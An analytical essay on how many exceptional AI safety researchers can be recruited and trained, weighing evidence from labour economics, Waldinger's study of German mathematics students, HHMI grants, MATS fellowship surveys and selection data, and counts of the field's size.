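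Even a long study of wages could not show whether the additional scientists were exceptional. In the short run, a raise pays exceptional and ordinary scientists more for work they would have done anyway, though it may keep some exceptional people from leaving. In the long run, the quality of the additional scientists depends on which students respond to higher pay. In Bell and colleagues' model, if pay rises by the same percentage for everyone, the additional entrants are weaker than the scientists already there.

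### When the people come but the posts do not

The collapse of the Soviet Union produced almost the opposite situation. Talented Russian mathematicians came to the United States for reasons largely unrelated to American demand, so the pool grew without a matching increase in posts. Agarwal and Gaule report that Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that the newcomers displaced American mathematicians.

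Displacement harms the people who have to leave, but it can still increase the number of exceptional researchers in a field. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people with posts in a field are exceptional, and that 100 newcomers arrive, 20 of them exceptional. If employers can identify those 20 and hire them in place of 20 weaker people, the number of exceptional researchers rises from 50 to 70 without any new posts. Agarwal and Gaule similarly argue that, for the progress of mathematics, it is highly desirable to have the most talented people doing the research.

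The result is less favourable if employers mainly use established newcomers to replace people who have not yet had time to prove themselves. A recent graduate who will be exceptional at 35 may have no record at 25 that compares with an established newcomer's. The field would then gain exceptional researchers now but lose some later, and a count made soon after the newcomers arrived would not include that loss.

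Adding posts quickly can leave few openings for later graduates and discourage new students. Suppose a field has 1,000 permanent posts and people hold them for 30 years, so about 33 become free each year. If funders double the number of posts over five years, employers hire about 233 people a year. When the expansion stops, hiring falls back to about 33 a year, although the field is still twice its former size. Students who began five years of training during the boom finish after six out of seven openings have disappeared. The next group of students may stay away, including able people with good alternatives. A slower expansion to the same size would give students a more reliable return on their training.

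### A young field with private money

AI safety is small compared with the occupations it recruits from, such as software engineering and academic computer science. Hiring another few hundred people from these occupations would hardly affect pay there, so Goolsbee's result need not apply to newcomers. It probably does apply to people with years of experience in AI safety. Their number cannot grow quickly, so if several funders and companies compete for them, much of the new money will go into their salaries.

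Evidence from inventors' pay applies better to AI companies than to charities. A company can offer an outstanding researcher a very large salary, so the ablest people who know about the field may already have enough financial reason to join. If so, raising these salaries further would mostly move people between employers. Charities that pay everyone about the same more closely resemble the example of a flat $150,000 salary, where higher pay brings in abler people. Many people in AI safety also work in it partly because they think it matters, and Bell and colleagues expect people with such motives to respond less to money, but even they have to be able to afford the training.

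The evidence on childhood contact is harder to apply. A funder cannot wait 20 years for children to grow up, and a talk or a short course may not affect an adult the way growing up among inventors affects a child. But adults, like children, cannot respond to what a field pays if they have never considered it, and most of the people who would be good at a young field may never have done so. Each new applicant has only a small effect on the others' chances of getting a post, as long as funders add posts at about the same rate as applicants arrive.

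Funding Olympiad contestants may be a cheaper place to start, because competitions have already identified thousands of able people and published their scores. Agarwal and Gaule think fellowships for particularly talented people would not be especially expensive. They estimate that contestants would have published about 10% more papers in total if those from poorer countries had published as much as those from rich countries with the same scores. Middle-income countries account for about three-fifths of that gain, because they send far more contestants than low-income countries. A funder looking only in the poorest countries would therefore miss most of it.

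## Can training turn able people into exceptional researchers?

Supporting people who have already shown great ability, such as Olympiad contestants, adds exceptional researchers only if the support changes what they go on to do. Graduates of a selective programme may be excellent researchers because it trained them well or because it chose people who would have excelled anyway.

Suppose that 30% of a fellowship's participants later publish at a leading conference, compared with 10% of the applicants it rejected. If 25% of the participants would have done so without the fellowship, the gap splits into

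30% − 10% = (30% − 25%) + (25% − 10%).

Training then accounts for five percentage points and selection for 15, so the fellowship has helped its participants much less than their record suggests. It may still help employers, who can hire its graduates without a long search. In the formula E = N × a × i × r × s, a programme that only selects people can raise r, the share of able people who get recognition and support, but it doesn't make anyone more able.

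The 25% is the hard number to estimate, because nobody can observe the same people without the fellowship. Researchers have to infer it from people who missed the training for reasons unrelated to their promise. A lottery creates such a group, and an arbitrary cut-off between nearly equal applicants roughly does too. Occasionally a historical event creates one on a larger scale.

### Students who lost their professors

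In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 18% of their mathematics professors, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) used these dismissals to measure how much a department's quality affects its doctoral students.

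The effect of training on researchers is usually hard to measure because the best students go to the best departments. Waldinger's data cover 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Of those from the ten best departments, 4.8% later had more than 100 citations, compared with 1.5% of the rest. But outstanding students often transferred to places such as Göttingen and Berlin to write their dissertations, so the gap reflects selection as well as training.

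The dismissals abruptly changed some departments but did not affect others. The University of Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and the University of Berlin five of its 13, while Hamburg lost none. Many posts stayed empty for years, and nearly all the dismissed professors emigrated, so they could hardly continue supervising their students. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' earlier work. He then compared how students' results changed in departments that lost more quality with how they changed in departments that lost less.

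Some departments improved by this measure. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematics professors, but its average rose because those three had fewer citations than their colleagues. These differences between departments helped Waldinger separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of having more students per professor.

| Outcome | All students | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more department quality |
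|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had at least one lifetime citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects. On a scale where students' success is normally distributed, each of the three percentages implies that the better department moved students up by 0.3–0.4 standard deviations. If the most able students gained as much as everyone else, roughly three to four times as many people would pass a threshold three standard deviations above the average.

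That calculation goes well beyond the data, though. Only 22 of the 690 students ever passed 100 citations, and most of Waldinger's outcomes measure much lower levels of success, such as having any citations at all. Better professors may have turned weak students into competent ones while doing little for the strongest.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the supervisor, because Waldinger's main measure is the average for the whole department. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), he found that the dismissals most harmed students whose own supervisors were highly cited. His work on established scientists also suggests that close collaboration matters. In an early version of a paper on the same dismissals, Waldinger found no sign that scientists produced less after good colleagues left their department. But losing a co-author of average quality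 reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

Besides depriving students of teaching, the dismissals interrupted dissertations and left exiled supervisors less able to recommend students for posts. Senior scientists also help their students get into journals. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) describes a "chaperone effect", in which publishing in a journal with a senior mentor helps a scientist to lead a later paper there, especially if the journal is prominent. Some of the damage to careers may therefore reflect lost contacts rather than lost skill. Persecution of the students themselves does not seem to explain the damage, since Waldinger got the same results when he left out Jewish students.

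### Long grants and the freedom to fail

Waldinger's students were beginners, whereas the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports biomedical scientists who already run their own laboratories. It tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets people change direction. Researchers with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) face shorter review cycles, promise results in advance and will struggle to renew a grant if their project fails.

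Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether the difference in terms affects the research. They compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked under the usual NIH rules. They gave more weight to prize-winners whose earlier records resembled those of the appointees, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

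The appointees published an estimated 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also moved into new topics more than the comparison group did. But they had more failures too, with about a third more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones.

Azoulay and his co-authors took the failures as a sign that the institute had not simply picked rising stars, because a rising star should have fewer failures. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because if someone writes 39% more papers and has about a third more failures, the share of their papers that fail has hardly changed. The share that reach the top 1%, however, has risen by about 40%.

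The comparison also can't fully rule out selection. The institute's reviewers saw research plans and heard opinions that don't appear in a publication record. If they were good at spotting people on the verge of a breakthrough, output would have jumped after the appointment even if the money did nothing. Because the appointees got generous funding, security and freedom together, the study can't show which of these mattered.

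Still, the study is the best evidence here that better funding terms can multiply the most influential work of people who are already very good. This is different from producing more exceptional researchers, because the same 73 people could write twice as many outstanding papers by taking risks, without becoming more skilled. The distinction may not matter much to a funder, but it means the study offers little support for the claim that five years of funding would turn promising newcomers into exceptional researchers.

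### What becomes of AI safety fellows

AI safety programmes mostly report where their graduates work. MATS, which had taken 446 fellows by early 2026, says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives preliminary results from a manual review of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also finds that around 80% still work in AI safety. More than 10% had gone on to do another fellowship, so two programmes may each count the same person as a success.

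These figures don't isolate the effect of a fellowship, because some fellows would have entered the field without it. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if the programme didn't exist. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, another 13% said alignment research with one, and 21% said working at a technology company on something else. The question covered only that winter, so some of those working elsewhere might have joined the field a year later.

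If 60 of every 100 fellows would have ended up in AI safety anyway, an 80% placement rate means the fellowship brought in 20 people. And if employers would have filled 15 of those 20 posts with someone equally good, the fellowship added only five researchers' worth of work to the field.

Fellows' own ratings also do not settle whether training can make able people exceptional researchers. Participants rated MATS's last programme 9.4 out of 10 on average. Pivotal, another AI safety fellowship, also gets high marks but warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and differ from research impact.

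Fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme judged that the depth of their technical skills had improved by an average of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and their taste in choosing research questions by 1.4. They may well be right, but people also learn from a few months of independent research, and nobody surveyed a similar group who had spent the winter doing that.

MATS asked its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 what the programme had done for them. Of the 123 who chose to answer, 32 said it had increased their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff. Skill was the most frequent single answer, but MATS concluded that connections and validation mattered most. That conclusion makes sense if we add up the answers about résumés, connections and references,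 which come to 75.

MATS says its respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Of the 106 it sorted by cohort, about two-thirds had published something since the programme and a third had a paper at a top-tier conference. Its figures on their employers are hard to believe. Among 18 respondents from one recent cohort, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models.

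Top-tier conferences publish thousands of papers a year, so a paper at one is a respectable achievement for a newcomer but not evidence of an exceptional researcher. The survey does not show how many alumni are exceptional, let alone how many became so because of MATS.

### The argument over missing evaluations

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety posted an audit of 17 talent programmes on the Effective Altruism Forum. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. The specialist estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

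The audit found MATS to be one of the more open programmes. In an earlier survey, 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated seem likely to have found another way into the research, so the results MATS attributes to its training might instead reflect its skill at choosing people.

A MATS staff member replied that the programme mainly tries to speed up strong people's move into the field, and that it does not expect every fellow to owe their job to MATS. The staff member cited an older survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, and about a quarter of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. According to the same reply, Coefficient Giving had studied MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results.

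Speeding up entry into the field is a reasonable aim, especially for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. But this is also a counterfactual effect, so measuring it takes the same kind of comparison. One would check whether fellows get their first post sooner than similar applicants whom MATS turned away. If MATS mainly speeds people up, it adds a year or so of research per fellow, which could be very valuable, but in the long run it adds few exceptional researchers whom the field would otherwise lack.

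The 78% figure combines "possibly" with "probably", and respondents had to guess what would otherwise have happened. Such guesses deserve more weight when the outcome is unusual and the person knows the circumstances well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". As a founder, he is well placed to judge that, though he cannot know what he or his colleagues would have started instead. One such organisation could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

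Some people in the discussion thought evaluation distracted from improving the programmes. Others thought the lack of it was close to negligent by the standards of global health, where funders expect stronger evidence than participants' opinions before spending millions. The audit prompted one programme, ML4Good, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

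### A study that could work

The cleanest test of training would be a lottery among applicants who are about equally good. MATS objects that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors would not accept people they had not picked. It also fears that a slightly weaker cohort would waste scarce mentoring, and notes that the most important results take 6–18 months to appear.

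A small change to the lottery would answer much of this objection. Each mentor could choose most of their fellows as usual, then name two people they would be equally happy to take for the final spot. A coin toss would decide which of the two got in. With about 100 mentors, one cohort would yield up to 100 pairs, and no mentor would have to take anyone they did not want.

Whether 100 pairs are enough depends on what the study is meant to detect. If p₀ is the share of people who would reach some outcome without the programme and p₁ the share with it, each group needs about

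n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The shares in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Without the programme | With it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety after 18 months | 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| Has a paper at a top conference | 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| Becomes an exceptional researcher | 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

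One cohort could show whether MATS gets people into the field. Exceptional researchers are much rarer than people who enter the field, so detecting even a doubling in their number would take 23 cohorts of 100 pairs, and then perhaps another five years to see what the last cohort achieves.

Measuring everyone's skill would be more practical than counting the exceptional researchers. A panel of experts could score each person's best work after 18 months without knowing who had been a fellow. If the scores were perfectly accurate, 100 people in each group would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, which is about the upper end of what Waldinger's results imply. If the scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true skill, the study would need about 400 people in each group, or four cohorts. Researchers could then use the normal curve to estimate how many more exceptional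 people the programme would produce, but they would have to assume that it helps the most able people as much as the rest.

Applicants who lose the lottery may join a different fellowship. The study would then compare MATS with the next best option, which is useful to somebody deciding whether to fund MATS but is weaker evidence of whether training works at all. If half of the applicants who lost got equally good training elsewhere, the measured difference would be half as large, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

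The specialist's own proposal, which requires no lottery, is to compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's admission cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 should differ only slightly in ability. If a much larger share of those just above it work in AI safety, the programme is the likely cause. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the career information is public because people list their jobs and publications online. However, programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications in this way.

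A cut-off study needs more people than a lottery, because only those near the cut-off are closely comparable. Most fellowships are too small to do one alone and would have to combine their data. MATS may be an exception. An analysis that MATS (2026) generated in May draws on applications from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations and alumni's publications, which is most of what a study would require. But before summer 2026 each research group made its own admission decisions, so an evaluator would have to use a separate cut-off for each group and then pool the results.

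Both designs cover borderline applicants, who may be the wrong people to study. Someone with experience at ML4Good said that it runs a course of 15 mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Applicants near the cut-off do not resemble those three. The specialist replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the greatest difference to borderline applicants.

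Neither of them had data, but the Howard Hughes study gives some reason to doubt the specialist's reply. Its appointees were already among the best young scientists in their fields, yet their output of highly influential work still seems to have increased greatly under better conditions. If AI safety fellowships work in a similar way, a study of borderline applicants would miss much of their value. A fellowship could test this by extending the lottery to its strongest applicants, guaranteeing them all a place but drawing lots for a further year or two of funding.

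## How large is the pool that AI safety can draw on?

Fellowships can choose only from the people who apply. To judge whether AI safety is short of people, we need to know how many already work in the field, how many are trying to get in, and how many have the skills but have never tried. Recruiters could enlarge the pool by persuading people in the last group to apply.

### People at safety organisations

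Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600 and 500.

McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and guessed its size. His technical list has 604 people at 67 active organisations. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, with 31.

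He estimates that the technical field grows by 21% a year, but this figure is unreliable because he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it is now. For example, he counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company began. On that assumption, the organisations on the new list had 386 people in 2022, not 300. Growth since then is 16% a year if the 2022 figure is 386, and 26% if it is 300.

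Several readers thought the numbers for large AI companies were too low, and McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating them. Another reader noticed that his revisions kept raising the figures for past years because he kept finding people he had missed. From the size of those revisions, the reader guessed that the true total was 50–100% higher, or 900–1,200 technical researchers.

Any such count also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year.

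### Safety research elsewhere

A count of safety organisations also leaves out researchers who study safety at ordinary universities and companies. The nearest thing to a 2026 count of this wider field is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that counts papers instead of people. For this count, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences.

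The model classed 101 papers as AI safety in 2023 and 744 in 2025. With one of the three conferences still to come, 2026 already had 999, or 8.3% of all accepted papers. The compilers found links to a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even allowing for that, more than four-fifths of the papers seem to come from people with no visible link to the organised field.

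Some of this growth may reflect how papers are labeled, because the boundary between safety and ordinary reliability work is unclear. The papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and only nine were on control, which studies safeguards that would hold even if a model worked against its operators.

Other broad counts also find far more people or papers than McAleese's list would suggest:

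- *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords.
- ETO's *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese one. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period.
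- ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Tsinghua University in Beijing fifth in the world for safety articles. McAleese's technical list does not include Tsinghua, and its only Chinese entry is a ten-person group at Peking University.

Counting authors overstates the size of the field, because a student who helped with one paper counts as much as someone who has worked on safety for ten years. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 post by someone who follows both the conferences and the safety community, guesses that the conferences have two to three times as much relevant work on present-day AI systems as the safety community's own channels. That gap is much smaller than the one between 600 researchers and 20,690 authors.

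The number of people we count in the pool changes how many exceptional researchers we should expect recruitment to add. Suppose 20 people meet the standard for an exceptional researcher. If they come from a pool of 600, one entrant in 30 is exceptional, and another 1,000 similar entrants would add about 33. If they come from a pool of 6,000, the same 1,000 entrants would add about three.

### Who applies to MATS

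Fellowship applications measure more directly how many people are trying to get into AI safety. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications and applicants' education levels for five cohorts.

| Cohort | Applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
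| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

MATS describes its latest cohort as about twice the size of the one three earlier. The actual ratio is 2.5, but this overstates the growth because it compares a summer cohort with a winter one, and winter cohorts attract fewer applicants. Between summer cohorts, applications rose by 23% and then by 52%. That is still faster than McAleese's estimate of growth in technical researchers, so more people are probably competing for each post.

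The five cohorts received 7,022 applications in total, from a smaller number of people because some applied more than once. The total excludes experienced researchers who go straight to a job.

The summary beneath the education table contradicts it. According to the summary, the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown and the share with a doctorate has shrunk modestly. In the table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, while the doctoral share rose in every cohort until the last, when it dropped from 28% to 8%.

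That drop is probably not real. The percentages for the first four cohorts add up to roughly 100%, but those for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants have no recorded education level. Depending on how many of them were at doctoral level, the cohort had between about 180 doctoral applicants, half as many as the previous cohort, and about 730, twice as many. Applicants probably became more highly educated up to early 2026, but the figures are too incomplete to tell whether that continued.

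The levels also seem to include degrees that people have not finished. Kidd says 20% of fellows do not yet have a bachelor's degree, but no more than 2% of applicants in any cohort fall into the table's lowest category, "no college". Kidd also says about 15% of fellows already have a PhD and the median fellow is 27.

Applicants have become more numerous and better educated, which is some evidence that later entrants are not getting weaker. But education is a poor proxy for research skill, and the skills learned in a doctorate in another subject may not transfer to AI safety.

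### Searching three million employees

Some people with useful skills may never have thought of applying. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in IT consultancies, which hire out large numbers of technical staff to clients. Coefficient Giving funded the study.

They gathered company names from their own contacts, web searches, a business database and the affiliations on machine-learning papers. They removed duplicates and very small or very young firms, screened the remaining 2,121 organisations, and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning services. These firms employ about 3.27 million people.

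Schons and colleagues were looking for people who can build and train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why training has gone wrong, and follow new research. Two reviewers judged 585 CVs from LinkedIn by this definition and accepted 153. The researchers then tested how well automatic methods reproduced those judgements. They chose three keyword filters and three language models, and combined the six classifications in a statistical model that accounts for methods making the same mistakes.

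The combined test accepts 79% of real experts (a *sensitivity* of 0.79) and wrongly accepts 7.4% of everyone else (a *specificity* of 0.926). That error rate does little harm when a quarter of the CVs belong to experts, as in the test set. Among 3.27 million people who are nearly all non-experts, it would produce about 242,000 wrong acceptances. If the firms had 1,121 experts, the test would find about 890 of them, and only one in 270 accepted CVs would belong to an expert.

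Simply counting the accepted CVs would therefore be useless. Schons and colleagues instead began with an assumption about how common experts are in firms of each size, and let the evidence from the CVs revise it. The rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × 0.79 / (1 − 0.926).

A positive result multiplies the odds by about 10.7. In the table, the third column applies this rule to the assumed share of experts. (The full method looks at the pattern of all six verdicts, so the evidence for a particular CV can be stronger or weaker.)

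| Employees in the firm | Experts assumed in advance | Chance that an accepted CV is an expert's | Firms | Estimated experts (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 54% | 284 | 166 (28–420) |
| 100–999 | 5% | 36% | 76 | 398 (134–823) |
| 1,000–9,999 | 1% | 10% | 23 | 154 (32–446) |
| 10,000 or more | 0.1% | 1% | 20 | 401 (57–1,474) |

The estimate for all 403 firms is 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. About half of them are at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, and the estimate for that half is more reliable because tiny errors in the false-positive rate have large effects at giant firms. A rate of 7.3% instead of 7.4% would change the number of wrong acceptances across the whole sample by about 3,300, which is about three times the final estimate. The rate was measured on only 432 non-expert CVs, so it is uncertain by more than a percentage point.

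The data were also poorest for the giant firms. Having language models read every CV would have cost too much, so Schons and colleagues generated artificial verdicts for these firms from the number of LinkedIn profiles that matched the keywords. They then halved the results, because the method had produced overestimates at firms where they could check it.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shares. When Schons and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic, they got nine experts among 2,000 employees, which they blamed on the artificial verdicts and on assumptions meant for consultancies. At OpenAI, language models that read the CVs accepted 397, 454 and 845 people, but the final estimate was 96. Shares that are far too low for an AI company may be about right for a consultancy. But if experts are much rarer or more common in consultancies than Schons and colleagues assumed, the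 true number could be well outside the interval.

### What the consultancies could do

Schons and colleagues also tested some firms directly. They approached 97, including 57 that were not among the 403 consultancies, and offered a two-month alignment project to those that did well in a paid three-day trial. Twenty applied and eight did the trial. Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people, who had to add to an existing research codebase a method that removes knowledge from a model in stages.

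Three firms scored over 90% and received a recommendation. Two more received a conditional one, and three received none. If both kinds of recommendation count as successes, five out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The firms had also volunteered and presumably sent some of their best people, so we can learn little from the trial about the typical expert in the estimate of 1,121.

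Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30–40% on the same task. Schons and colleagues took this as a sign that good consultancies can do work that AI cannot replace. But these models date from summer 2025, and current ones may compare quite differently.

The trial does show that some people outside the field can do a difficult piece of safety research to a high standard within days. If the estimate is right, consultancies have nearly twice as many people with the necessary skills as McAleese counted in technical safety research. But even very competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the work's goals and direct it.

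Choosing what to work on is a different skill from doing the work well. MATS makes a similar distinction between "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments about safety into new lines of research, and "iterators", who develop those lines through experiments. A third group, "amplifiers", manages and supports the other two. Kidd says that iterators make up most of the field and most of the people employers want to hire. Employers rarely advertise for connectors, because anyone good at that work is already well known and often runs an organisation.

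Consultants who need someone else to set their research direction don't meet even Kidd's standard for iterators, whom he expects to have strong research taste. Hiring them could let exceptional researchers get much more done, but it would add few exceptional researchers unless some of the consultants learned to choose good problems. It would also use up the time of people who can direct research. If one senior researcher can direct ten consultants, 1,121 consultants would need about 112 senior researchers, more than the roughly 100 mentors in a MATS cohort.

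Kidd expects AI coding tools to reduce the technical skill that safety research requires and to make management skills scarcer. If he is right, a pool of people who can carry out a specified method will become less valuable, but people who can judge which methods are worth trying will still be hard to replace.

### How much talent is outside the community?

Much of organised AI safety grew out of two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists of the LessWrong forum. A computational physicist argued there that these communities contain only a tiny part of the world's skill, and that organisations that hire only from them therefore exclude over 99% of possible applicants.

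The physicist generously estimated that the two communities have 20,000 members, half of them in the United States, and estimated their professions from a survey of LessWrong readers. By these estimates, the communities include 0.13% of American software engineers and about 1.5% of American physicists.

The communities may have a larger share of the most able people. The physicist assumed that members' IQs are normally distributed with the usual spread and an average of 128, an estimate based on scores they report in surveys. The communities would then have about one in 3,000 of the people in rich countries with an IQ above 130, and about one in 115 of those above 160. Self-reported scores are unreliable, and IQ is not the same as research skill. But even on these favourable assumptions, about 99% of the people with an IQ above 160 are outside the communities.

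Most outsiders will never want to work on AI safety, so these figures give only an upper limit. But the limit is so high that this hardly weakens the argument. If one in 1,000 American software engineers were willing to switch, that would be 4,400 people, seven times McAleese's count of technical researchers.

The objections in the discussion were mainly about whether outside knowledge helps. One participant thought that the usual ways of thinking about minds and machines are so misleading that people should work on alignment from scratch, and that deferring to existing research would be catastrophic. Another replied that most of the evidence on a hypothesis from the community's own agenda, that different learning systems converge on the same concepts, had come from machine-learning researchers outside the community. Of the others, one suggested that a small group may need some isolation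 to develop original ideas, much as distinct species evolve on islands, and another answered that an echo chamber is bad for finding the truth.

Alignment is so young that a newcomer has far less to read than in an established part of physics and can reach the frontier quickly. An experienced outsider who can be persuaded to join therefore needs less time to get up to speed than they would in most sciences.

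That persuasion was difficult for a long time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics used to dismiss alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Academics have since become more interested, as the growth in conference papers also suggests. If the field's reputation kept able researchers away, later entrants could be better than earlier ones.

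### Recruiting physicists

John Wentworth, who proposed the median researcher problem, wants the field to be much more selective about whom it approaches. His 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers similarly choose problems they can make progress on and avoid the ones that matter most.

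He partly blames recruitment. Most newcomers, he says, had come through effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He argues that people at this level see nowhere to start on the hardest problems, so they take up easier ones. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist, who have experience finding a way into problems that nobody has yet made tractable.

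On this view, consultants who can implement a method in three days would mostly help the field work faster on problems that are easy to study rather than those that matter most. Tail statistics also favour recruiting stronger entrants. In the earlier example, 1,000 entrants who average half a standard deviation higher add as many exceptional researchers as 4,600 ordinary entrants. The gain depends on how well skill at physics carries over to alignment, which nobody has measured.

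Some readers doubted that it carries over well. One thought alignment requires an unusual combination of abilities that a physics postdoc may lack, such as inventing new concepts, noticing one's own confusion, and moving easily between detail and the overall picture. Another called it absurd to think only people at that level can do real work, and wanted funders to support promising people long enough for them to find their own direction. A third questioned whether the most useful safety research of the previous year had needed advanced physics.

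An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised disagreed with his low opinion of mainstream work, and defended research on interpretability and on supervising AI systems through debate. Much of the dispute over physicists comes from this disagreement about whether current research is mostly on the right problems. If it is, the field can use many more people who are good at experiments. If Wentworth is right that it isn't, adding such people does little, and the relevant pool is the much smaller number who could open up a new line of research.

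Deliberate recruitment has been tried too little to settle the question. One participant, who knew the work of two French groups that recruit for AI safety, said the groups had mostly found people already motivated to work on the problem. They had found no doctoral students to work on alignment, but the participant said they had not tried to.

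## How well can AI safety programmes tell who will be exceptional?

With a fixed number of places, a larger pool adds exceptional researchers to AI safety only if somebody can pick them out from the other applicants. This is recognition, the r in E = N × a × i × r × s.

Recognising exceptional people costs money, so it affects the return on investing in them. Somebody has to read the applications, mark the tests and hold the interviews, and the people who judge research talent best are usually busy doing research. Applicants spend time on it too. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered questions from 13 mentors and got three interviews as a result. The applicant eventually accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer.

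### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

The May 2026 analysis of selection at MATS is the most detailed evidence on how well a programme picks people, but some of its summaries contradict its tables. For example, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that people who applied to work on computing infrastructure got through most stages at higher rates than those in the main, experimental track. In the table, the infrastructure applicants did worse at every stage, and 2.2% of them received offers, compared with 6.4% in the experimental track. The analysis is also unsigned, is not on MATS's website, and appears to be partly machine-written, so its interpretations may not be MATS's official view.

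The counts for summer 2026 are more dependable than the commentary:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one research group | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

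MATS first used a language model to screen applications and score those that passed. In the experimental track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS used the scores to decide who reached the final stage, where mentors' research groups reviewed their own applicants. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who got no offer went on a waiting list.

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* checks whether applicants' scores agreed with mentors' choices. In the experimental track, a randomly chosen applicant ranked by mentors had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is partly circular, because applicants with low scores rarely got far enough for a mentor to see them. Among finalists, the figure is 68%.

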